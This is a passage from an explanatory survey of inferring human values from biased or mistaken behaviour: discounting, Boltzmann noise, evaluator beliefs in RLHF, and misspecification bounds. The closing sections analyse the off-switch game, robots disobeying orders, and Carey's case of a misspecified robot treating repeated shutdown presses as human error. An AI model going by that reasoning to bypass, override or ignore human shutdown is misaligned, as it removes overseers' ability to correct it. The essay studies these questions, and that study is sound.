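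For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that rested raters value A 1 point more than B, strained raters value A 3 points less than B, and each group provides half of the labels. Then 38.9% of the labels favor A, and the program fits a gap of 0.45 points in B's favor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this effect as a hypothesis and give a plan for testing it, but they have not measured it.

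### Temptation and a closed noodle shop

A program can avoid such errors if its observation model describes the bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt at this. It mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

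One bias they model is *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). A larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. If both rewards are a month further away, the person prefers to wait, because $110 after 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. A person is *sophisticated* if they foresee such reversals and *naive* if they don't.

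Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with walks to a restaurant. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 18. The donut shop is four steps away, the cafe is two steps beyond it, and k is 1. At the start, the donut is worth 10/5 = 2 and the meal 18/7 = 2.57, so the person sets off for the cafe. At the shop door, the donut is worth 10 and the meal only 18/3 = 6, so a naive person goes in. A sophisticated person expects this and takes a seven-step route that avoids the shop, because at the start the meal by that route is worth 18/8 = 2.25, still more than the donut's 2.

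An observer who knows both k and the donut's value, and knows that the person is naive, can infer a range for the meal's value from the first walk. The person set out for the cafe, so the meal must be worth more than 14. They gave in at the door, so it must be worth less than 30. An observer who assumes that people don't discount would conclude from the choice of the donut that the meal is worth less than 10.

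Evans and colleagues don't give their program this knowledge. The program uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's preferences, beliefs, impatience, noisiness and type (naive, sophisticated or neither) all at once. This often leaves several explanations open. In one case, someone takes the long route to the cafe and passes a noodle shop that is closed. They may have been avoiding donuts, or wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The walk is evidence that they like noodles if they firmly believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

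In another test, the person ends up with donuts on two walks out of three. A model without time inconsistency infers that they prefer donuts. The full model assigns a 59% probability to a preference for the cafe, because on the third walk the person seems to take a detour deliberately to avoid temptation. The researchers showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is also consistent with an even split.

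People's inferences depended on what else they knew. In a separate experiment, 120 subjects who knew that the walker was well informed, and who had already seen evidence of a preference for the cafe, rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Subjects without this background more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference, and the model's ranking was similar. These experiments show that the program's inferences are somewhat like a human observer's, but not that either is right about the walker, who is fictional. Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative to human judgment is a priority.

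Researchers have since modeled other limits on planning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases in what people pay attention to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers how far ahead people look, which can vary with the situation. The method learns one reward function and several policies, each based on the sum of that reward over a different number of future steps. Another component then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

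Kim and colleagues tested the method on 52 people who played a street-crossing game and 47 who played a highway driving game. Its top prediction matched the player's next action 64.7% of the time in the first game and 71.8% in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard IRL method. Its estimates of players' foresight also correlated with self-reported anxiety in one game and impulsivity in the other. But they acknowledge that different combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behavior, so better predictions don't establish that the learned reward is what the players cared about.

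### Why a biased person can reveal more

An observer who knew the walker's bias could infer from the donut walk that the meal was worth between 14 and 30. Someone who didn't discount would have revealed less, because walking straight to the cafe would have shown only that the meal was worth more than 10.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many biases can have this effect. They begin with the standard calculation for planning, the *Bellman update*, which gives the value V of a state s as

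V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)).

The sum covers every state s′ that might come next. P is the probability of reaching it, r is the immediate reward, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Repeating this calculation until the values settle gives a rational *planner*, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. Changing one part of the formula gives a biased planner:

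| Part of the formula | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann noise |
| The probabilities P | Good outcomes become more likely than they are | Optimism |
| The reward r | Losses count for more than equal gains | Loss aversion |
| The weight γ | Later rewards count for less | Short-sightedness |
| The sum of present and future reward | The larger of the two counts most | Attention only to the peak of an experience |

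In one simulation, a robot watches a driver merge into traffic and tries to infer which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars under all four, so the robot learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges there in most cases, but leaves the road to overtake if the desire for speed is strong enough. The robot gains about half of the information it needs to identify the reward function from this driver.

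Even random noise in a person's choices can be informative about their values. Suppose one option is better than another by either 1 or 2 points of reward. A perfectly rational person picks it every time, so their choices don't show whether the gap is 1 or 2. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks it 73.1% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88.1% if it is 2. An observer who knows β can distinguish the two cases by counting enough choices. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems of this kind, the rational policy carries no information about the reward, while the Boltzmann policy identifies it completely.

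They also simulated each bias in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For every bias except their version of loss aversion, there was at least one strength at which a robot with the correct model learned more from the biased person than it could from a rational one. The benefit disappears if the robot has the wrong model, and treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could leave the robot worse off than ignoring the person's behavior and keeping its prior. In many cases, though, a robot that knew only the type of bias and guessed its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

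All the people in these experiments were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that to measure accuracy with real subjects, they would have needed to know the subjects' true reward functions. To learn those from what the subjects did or reported, they would first have had to assume which biases the subjects had.

### False beliefs about what an AI did

A rater with clear values and no temptation to resist can still reward the wrong behavior after misreading what happened. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball and seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, so the evaluators gave the hand good ratings.

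*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believes happened. If the program's model of the evaluator includes the belief that the hand was holding the ball, the program can infer that the evaluator values grasping. This follows the same pattern as Yudkowsky's five-step correction.

In their model, each behavior has features, and the evaluator attaches a value to each one. A behavior's true worth is the sum of each feature's value times how strongly that feature is present. The evaluator's score is the same sum, but uses how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present. The program receives the scores, the true features and the believed features, and has to infer the values.

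Lang and Forré give an example of code with four possible features: a security vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. They assume an evaluator who values these at −5, −2, 1 and 3, respectively. In the table below, the feature strengths come from Lang and Forré, and the scores are invented.

| Code block | What the evaluator believes is there | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Syntax errors 1, validity 1 | 1 |
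| 2 | Simplicity 1, validity 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Syntax errors 3, validity 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Validity 1 (and a vulnerability the evaluator missed) | 3 |

The first three scores imply that syntax errors are worth −2, simplicity 1 and validity 3. Block 4 has a vulnerability but still scores 3, the value of validity alone. A program that ignored the evaluator's beliefs would therefore infer that the evaluator doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

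A program that accounts for the fact that the evaluator missed the vulnerability avoids this mistake, but it has no evidence about how much vulnerabilities matter. The evaluator never believed one was present, so the four scores would be the same whatever value the evaluator placed on vulnerabilities. The program could infer a positive value and reward insecure code. Lang and Forré call this problem *ambiguity*, which means that some changes to the values leave every score the same but alter the true worth of some behavior.

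A fifth block removes the ambiguity. It is valid and has a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. It scores −2, and subtracting the 3 points for validity gives −5 for the vulnerability. The evaluator is still wrong about block 4, but the program can now value it correctly. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that evaluators believe they see can be added and subtracted to produce every combination that can actually occur.

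The weak point is that someone has to supply the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a *covering* model, which must be able to represent all the values and scores that the true belief model can, but need not match it. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, it gives the correct values. But a more flexible model can leave more ambiguity than the true one. They suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

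An evaluator can also see exactly what happened and be wrong about what the AI will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. An evaluator who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road. If the car trained on that preference drives less well than expected, it may take the cliff road and go off the edge.

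In their preference model, raters therefore judge an action by how they imagine the AI will behave afterward. In their study, changing human raters' beliefs about the AI's abilities significantly changed the raters' preferences. This suggests that developers could tell raters what the AI can do before asking for feedback, instead of correcting for the raters' beliefs later, as Lang and Forré propose.

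### People who are still learning

Some errors fade as a person gains experience. A viewer new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they prefer thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person. The learner finds out how rewarding each choice is, but the observer sees only the choices.

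They first assume only that the learner is *no-regret*, which means it may make any mistakes as long as the average value it loses per choice shrinks toward zero. An observer can then find the best option by predicting that it is whatever the learner chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on these predictions loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does.

The observer can't recover the rest of the reward function. Suppose the learner always picks thrillers. These choices are optimal if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, but also if all genres are equally good. No method can tell these cases apart, so the observer's error may never shrink. Ng and Russell faced the same difficulty with an expert who never errs.

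The other learner they consider chooses with Boltzmann noise, based on estimates of the reward that become accurate over time. The observer can count how often this learner picks each option and convert the frequencies into values, as if the learner had known the true reward from the start. For example, suppose a viewer with β = 1 values thrillers 2 points more than comedies. The viewer picks each equally often for the first 100 evenings and then picks thrillers 88.1% of the time. On average, the observer would estimate a gap of about 1.68 from the overall frequencies after 1,000 evenings and 1.96 after 10,000.

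Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a bound on this method's error. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error shrinks. The bound is weaker when the learner rarely picks some options. The observer also has to know β.

More data helps here because the learner eventually finds out what is good. The raters who favored answer B three-quarters of the time would improve only if some experience corrected them.

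### Setting β separately for each label

Horter and colleagues address persistent bias in chatbot training by giving each label its own β. They illustrate this kind of error with the *Linda problem*. People read about a woman who was active in social causes as a student, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That judgment can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

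For each comparison, a language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's rationality parameter is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. On the larger of their two datasets, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.2 therefore has a β of 0.998, and one with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002.

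The judge assesses the answer the rater chose as well as whether the question invites a bias. A correct answer to the Linda problem is valuable evidence, which a method that distrusted every answer to such questions would discard. When the researchers removed the information about which answer the rater chose, accuracy on their smaller dataset fell to 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. Accuracy was 54.6% when they used only that information.

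The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including the sunk cost fallacy and the gambler's fallacy. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases and 29 types of bias. The researchers reduced each question to one correct and one biased answer. They simulated biased raters by creating three labels that favored the biased answer for every one that favored the correct answer. They fitted a reward model to these labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model.

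With β fixed at 1, the trained model gave the correct answer on CogBias only 1.8% of the time. With a separate β for each label, it was correct 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. On BRU, it scored about 10% with a fixed β and 49.2% with separate βs. The latter score was 8.3 points higher than the untrained model's, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant. A test of general truthfulness showed no significant loss.

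The researchers repeated the CogBias experiment with other proportions of biased labels:

| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognized bias. On BRU, the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which rated the biased answer as more biased than the correct one in 98.0% of pairs. On CogBias, a much smaller model did so in 82.2% of pairs. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 types of bias that this smaller model recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four types where it was close to guessing.

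### How far apart the two values of β must be

The following derivation is the present author's own. It shows when labels like these lead to the correct preference. Consider one question on its own, with three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. Let g be the reward of the correct answer minus the reward of the biased one. Let β_b be the rationality parameter for the biased labels and β_u the one for the unbiased label. Horter and colleagues' loss for a label is −ln σ(β × gap), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and the gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the other's. The total loss is

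L(g) = −3 ln σ(−β_b g) − ln σ(β_u g).

Its slope is

L′(g) = 3β_b σ(β_b g) − β_u σ(−β_u g).

At g = 0 both σ terms equal one half, so the slope there is (3β_b − β_u)/2. The loss curve has a single minimum. If the slope at zero is negative, the minimum lies at a positive g, and the program prefers the correct answer. This happens only if

β_u > 3β_b.

If there are n biased labels for every unbiased one, n replaces the 3. When both parameters are 1, the best fit is g = −ln 3, the same wrong answer as before. Halving β_b raises g only to −0.58. Lowering β_b to 0.1 raises g to +1.64, which makes the inferred preference correct.

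The inequality explains why no fixed β worked. Horter and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, but a fixed β makes β_u and β_b equal, so their ratio is always 1. The inequality also fits the decline in the last column of the table, because a higher proportion of biased labels requires a wider separation between β_u and β_b. The fit is only approximate, because a real reward model learns from many questions at once and can apply what it learns from one to another.

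By the same reasoning, a poor judge can do harm that the main experiment could hardly have detected. If three in four labels are correct but the judge mistakes the correct answer for the biased one, the program will learn the wrong preference whenever the β for the correct labels is less than a third of the β for the biased ones. Horter and colleagues report that a poor judge did no further harm, but the main experiment had three biased labels for every correct one, and accuracy under a fixed β was already close to zero.

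### Where the standard of "unbiased" comes from

In the Linda problem, probability theory determines which answer is right. The researchers used such known answers to create the biased labels, choose k and θ, and score the results. They also gave the CogBias judge 20 annotated examples of each type of bias. For some types, the judge consistently chose the wrong answer as the biased one. The researchers reversed its scores for those types, which they could identify only because the examples gave them an outside standard.

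Horter and colleagues recognize that overriding what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This reply is strong for errors in probability, which most people would accept as errors once someone explained them. It is weaker for the donut example, where Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as the person's real preferences, so giving in at the shop door counts as a failure. Someone else might argue that the craving was the real preference and the plan to eat at the cafe was wishful thinking, and the route the person walked fits both views.

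The smoker's case seems easier because an observer can judge the smoking by the smoker's own wish to quit. Yudkowsky similarly removed Fred's hatred because Fred himself disapproved of it. But an observer usually learns of such a wish from what the smoker says, and people may report regrets because they think they ought to have them. To use the wish as a standard, the observer needs another observation model that describes how people talk about their own mistakes.

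## What a wrong model of human error does to inference and obedience

Every observation model simplifies how people behave, so every one is partly wrong. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumed observation model and how the person behaves. More data doesn't fix it, because even with unlimited data a program will settle on whichever reward function best explains the data under its false assumptions.

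Whether this does harm depends on how the robot uses the reward function. If the robot only has to take the best path, the learned reward function must identify the best policy correctly. If the best path may be blocked, the robot must also be able to choose among the others, so the reward function must rank the policies correctly.

### A wrong noise level

The mildest mismatch is a wrong value of the rationality parameter β. A program can infer only the product of β and the reward from someone's choices, so if it assumes the wrong β, it will scale the reward to compensate. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives conditions under which this scaling is the only effect. The expert's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the expert must choose with the kind of noise that maximum entropy IRL assumes. An expert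 whose true parameter is β_E then behaves exactly like one with the assumed β and reward weights β_E/β times as large. The program can learn those weights if they fall within the limit it sets on the size of rewards.

For example, if a person with β = 1 values A 2 points more than B, a program that assumes β = 2 will infer a gap of 1 point. It will still rank A above B, and it will get the order right in every other comparison too.

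Villin and colleagues still find a loss that more demonstrations can't remove. Their measure gives a policy credit for randomness as well as reward, but a policy that favors the right option can still score badly by being too random. With a gap of 2 and β = 2, the ideal policy by this measure chooses A 98.2% of the time. The program's learned gap of 1 makes it choose A only 88.1% of the time, which lowers its score by about 0.065 points. If the rescaled reward isn't too far from the true one, the loss is at most proportional to the square of β_E/β − 1. A robot that always takes the better option loses no reward.

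### Mismatches that change the ranking

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which other mismatches between the person and the assumed model are harmless, meaning that a program with unlimited data would still learn a reward function that ranks policies correctly, or at least one with the correct best policies.

If the program assumes Boltzmann rationality, it is certain to learn the right ranking of policies only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, with any β, even one that depends on what the person values. Learning which policies are best is guaranteed under a much weaker condition: the person has to take every action some of the time and, in every situation, take the best actions most often.

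In an invented example, three paths are worth 3, 2 and 0 points to a walker, who takes them 60%, 15% and 25% of the time. A program that assumes β = 1 infers that the best path beats the middle one by ln(60/15), or 1.39 points, and the worst one by ln(60/25), or 0.88 points. It correctly identifies the best path but ranks the worst above the middle one. If a fallen tree blocks the best path, a robot using the inferred reward function will take the path worth 0 instead of the one worth 2.

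Someone who habitually gives in to temptation fails even the weaker condition, because in some situations they take a worse action most often. If a program assumes perfect choice, any mismatch with the person's actual behavior can make it misidentify the best policies. Under the maximum entropy model, the ranking stays correct when the noise level is wrong, but not when any other part of the model is wrong.

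These statements concern guarantees, and a program without one may still do well. But simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that the danger is real. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality reduced accuracy far more than the differences among the biases did. In one grid world, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom because the reward at the top is farther away than that. A Boltzmann-rational person would usually take that route only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller, although the person never considered the top one.

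### Small errors about time and the world

An observation model for sequences of actions also includes a discount factor for later rewards and a description of what each action does. Skalse and Abate proved that if either is wrong, almost no natural model can guarantee that even the best policies are identified correctly. They presumed that nearly correct values would still produce a similar ranking of policies, but left the question for later work.

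Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, and the person's actions have some effect on what happens next, then the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

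Their explanation uses a small environment in which an agent can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. In a version with invented numbers, a traveler can stop at an inn. Going straight is worth 0. The walk to the inn is worth −1 to the traveler and the walk from there is worth 0, so the detour is worth −1. The traveler's discount factor is 0.90 per step, but the program assumes 0.91.

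From enough noisy choices, the program learns that the detour is 1 point worse. One reward function that fits gives 181 points for reaching the inn and −200 for leaving it, since 181 − 0.91 × 200 = −1. With the traveler's real discount factor, the same rewards give 181 − 0.90 × 200 = +1, so the detour looks better. A developer who later corrected the discount factor but kept the learned rewards would make the robot's choice worse. Larger rewards of the same kind would make the discrepancy arbitrarily large.

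An error about what actions do has a similar effect. Suppose that on ice, a step to the right lands the walker directly right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 point for each of these landings. Another might give −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal. In both, the signs are reversed for steps to the left. Both functions average 1 point for a step to the right, so they produce the same behavior on ice. On a dry floor, a step to the right always lands directly right, so someone with the second reward function would want to step left. A program that watches the walker on ice but assumes the floor was dry will learn that stepping right is good, which may be the opposite of what the walker would want on a dry floor.

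Skalse and Abate also considered people whose behavior differs only slightly from what the model predicts. If β is 1, someone who values A by 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses A 49.75% of the time. A deviation of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Ruling out very small rewards doesn't solve this, because adding 100 points to both options makes the rewards large without changing the choices.

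One condition covers all these cases. For the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models, the learned reward is certain to lie within a given distance of the true one only if the person behaves as the model predicts for *some* reward function within that distance. A bias is therefore harmless if it changes behavior in the same way that slightly different values would.

All these results describe the worst case. The traveler's choices don't favor 181 and −200 over −1 and 0, but a program that prefers small rewards would correctly pick −1 and 0. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might remove the bad cases. The modeler would then have to be sure that the person's real values are among the ones that remain.

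### When the damage is bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also began with a negative result. They measured the error in a human model by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behavior, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They proved that when actions vary continuously, even an arbitrarily small divergence can lead the program to an enormous error about the reward.

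Their example is equivalent to a person setting a dial between 0 and 1. The unknown part of the reward, θ, determines which end of the dial the person likes. People with θ near 0 like low settings, but they greatly overvalue a very narrow range of settings around 1. The range is so narrow that this error barely changes their behavior overall. But if such a person's only demonstration happens to be a setting of 1, the program infers that θ is near 1, which is almost as wrong as it could be.

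Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the program observes. They then proved a bound that applies when such contrived biases are absent:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The average is over the situations the person actually encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of each action responds to θ. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. A better human model with half the divergence would halve the bound on the squared error.

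The bound requires *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Hong and colleagues explain this informally as ruling out reversals, such as someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla switching to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. They also give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

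The formal condition is stricter than the chocolate example suggests. Christiano's team assumed that raters answer 10% of questions at random. Such raters never reverse a preference, but their chance of picking the worse option levels off at 5% as the gap grows. A curve that levels off this way bends upward, so this ordinary model of careless raters violates the condition when gaps are large.

Hong and colleagues also derived a bound for a wrong discount factor, and the bound shrinks in proportion to the error in that factor. This is consistent with the result about the traveler because the two analyses make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one value of θ fits the data best. If the program started with the correct value of 0 for the walk from the inn, only the reward for reaching the inn would be unknown, and the program would learn its correct value of −1 with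 either discount factor.

Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards, because two reward functions can be numerically close yet rank policies in opposite orders. The bound can also be too loose to help. With two actions and rewards of at most 1, assuming a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90 gives a maximum divergence of 4.4, while a model that gives each action a 50% chance when the person always picks the same one has a divergence of only 0.69.

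The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred reward was small whenever the human model diverged little from their actual behavior. Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players. As they gradually shifted the program's human model from near-perfect play toward this policy, the program's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily.

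In each of these experiments, the program had to infer a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. This leaves little room for the false explanations that cause trouble in the traveler's case. The experiments support using better models of people for narrow tasks, but they are weak evidence about inferring a person's values in general.

In 2026, Villin and colleagues made the safe cases more precise. They proved that in environments where a robot can ask for demonstrations, its loss is at most roughly the sampling error, which shrinks with more data, plus a term proportional to the expert's own loss. In a new environment, the bound has a further term that more data doesn't remove, because the best choices there may depend on parts of the reward that none of the demonstrations could reveal. The proof assumes that a single reward function close to the true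 one explains the expert's behavior in every environment studied. Skalse and Abate's condition permits this kind of mismatch between the two reward functions. The assumption covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal, but not one who is careful on dry floors and misjudges ice.

Another option is to assume less about the person. The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved for observers of a no-regret learner extends to tasks with many situations, adding at most one point of loss per situation. But it still covers only the best action, not the rest of the reward function.

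### The off-switch game with a fallible human

A wrong model of human error also affects whether a robot should let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so asking first has an expected value of 0.7.

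Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. The robot gets +1 if the action is good and the human allows it, and −1 if the action is bad and the human allows it by mistake. Asking is therefore worth

0.7 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × ε = 0.7 − ε.

This is more than 0.4 only if ε is below 0.3.

| Human's error rate ε | Value of acting at once | Value of asking |
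|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A robot that believes ε is 0.4 will act without asking, because it expects 0.4 from acting and only 0.3 from asking. If ε is really 0.1, asking would have yielded 0.6, so the robot loses 0.2 on average each time. It also does harm in 30% of cases instead of 3%. In this example the opposite mistake loses only 0.1 on average, because a robot that believes ε is 0.1 when it is really 0.4 will ask and get 0.3 instead of 0.4.

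A robot that underestimates the human may also fail to discover its error. If it never asks the human questions, it gets no answers that could show the human is right nine times in ten.

The figure of 0.3 follows from a simple rule. When good and bad outcomes are equally large, the robot should ask only if the human's error rate is below the chance that the robot's own best guess is wrong. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should therefore ask only a human who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell's team proved the general result that a robot that is certain should defer only to a human who never errs. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's judgment is poor.

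Asking helps only because the human's answer depends on whether the action is good. If the human allowed the action with a fixed probability q regardless of its value, asking would be worth 0.4q, which is never more than the 0.4 the robot expects from acting without asking. The robot would then have no reason to preserve the switch.

In the paper's model of human error, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. With the Boltzmann formula and β = 1, the human misjudges an action worth +1 or −1 26.9% of the time, so asking is worth 0.431, barely more than acting. With β = 0.8, the error rate is 31%, and the robot should act without asking. (Here a higher β means fewer errors, whereas in the paper β = 0 means a perfectly rational human.) *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics,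 which the robot still has to estimate correctly.

Benavoli and colleagues' 2025 version of the game includes a penalty for communicating, which further narrows the range of human error rates at which asking is worthwhile. In the numerical example, with a penalty of 0.1 per question, the error rate must be below 0.2.

### When disobedience helps

The same reasoning applies to orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and colleagues compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the human values and acts on that estimate. They conclude that if the human isn't perfectly rational and the robot's model is right, the second robot can always do better.

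For example, suppose a person repeatedly orders a robot to choose between the same two options, and each order independently has an 80% chance of being right. An obedient robot is right 80% of the time, while a robot that follows the majority of eleven past orders is right about 99% of the time because it disobeys the mistaken orders.

This advantage disappears if the errors are systematic. If the person orders the wrong option three times in four, an obedient robot is still right a quarter of the time, but the robot that follows the majority is almost always wrong, and the orders it disobeys are the correct ones.

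Milli and colleagues studied a different mismatch, in which the robot's list of features doesn't match what the person cares about. A robot with extra features is too obedient but still does better than a blindly obedient one. A robot with missing features is not obedient enough and may do worse than if it had always followed orders.

Suppose Alice's robot is at a fork and knows only that she dislikes extra moves. It has no concept of lava. She orders it to take the five-move path instead of the three-move path, which crosses lava. However much she dislikes each move, the robot can't find a reason to prefer the longer path, so it treats her order as a mistake, takes the short path and drives into the lava. An extra feature, such as the color of the ground, has the opposite effect. The robot can then explain almost any order by supposing that Alice likes the color of the ground along the path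 she chose, so it obeys even when she has made a mistake.

The researchers also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. A robot that acts on the most likely values given the orders so far should almost always obey the first order, because the values that seem most likely after one order are ones that justify it. If Alice's robot would disobey her first order, its model probably lacks something she cares about, and it should be more obedient. The test can miss a gap when another feature could explain the order. If the short path also crossed mud, the robot could obey because of the mud and later drive across lava where there was no mud.

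Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that machines should sometimes refuse orders, but that human operators should not accept every refusal, because machines make mistakes too. To apply this advice, an operator needs a way to tell a refusal based on better information from one like that of Alice's robot.

### A wrong model can remove the reason to defer

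Ryan Carey used this problem to object to the off-switch argument in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximize a reward that only the human knows. Carey accepts that a robot has reason to obey a shutdown command if the command gives it information about which actions are valuable. But he describes scenarios in which a programmer's error in the robot's model of possible reward functions removes this reason.

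Suppose that, in the off-switch example, a programming error leaves out every reward function under which the action is bad. The robot is then certain that the action is worth +1, although the real probability of that is 0.7. It values acting at 1 and asking at 1 − ε, so it acts without asking any human who might err. Pressing the switch won't change this belief, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero, so the robot will interpret even urgent, repeated presses as human mistakes.

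The off switch is supposed to protect people from errors in the robot's program. In Carey's scenarios, the same errors that make the robot dangerous also make it ignore the switch. He therefore argues for systems that would obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, a system might obey as long as programmers had verified one small module, even if the rest of the model was wrong.

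### Unequal costs of error

One reply is that wrongly deferring usually does much less harm than wrongly refusing. Yudkowsky's programmer gave Aileen this as one reason to lean toward deference.

Suppose the robot is 95% sure that an action is worth +1, but the action is worth −10 if the robot is wrong. Acting without asking is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. Asking a human who answers wrongly with probability ε is worth 0.95 × (1 − ε) − 0.5 × ε = 0.95 − 1.45ε, which is higher as long as ε is below about 0.34. If the possible harm were only −1, asking would be better only for ε below 0.05. The larger harm therefore makes it worthwhile to defer to a much less reliable human, and an overestimate of ε is less likely to change the robot's decision.

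The two kinds of human error also matter differently. Let p be the probability that the action is good and L the size of the harm if it is bad. The human wrongly stops a good action with probability s and wrongly allows a bad one with probability m. Asking is better than acting at once if

p × s < (1 − p) × L × (1 − m).

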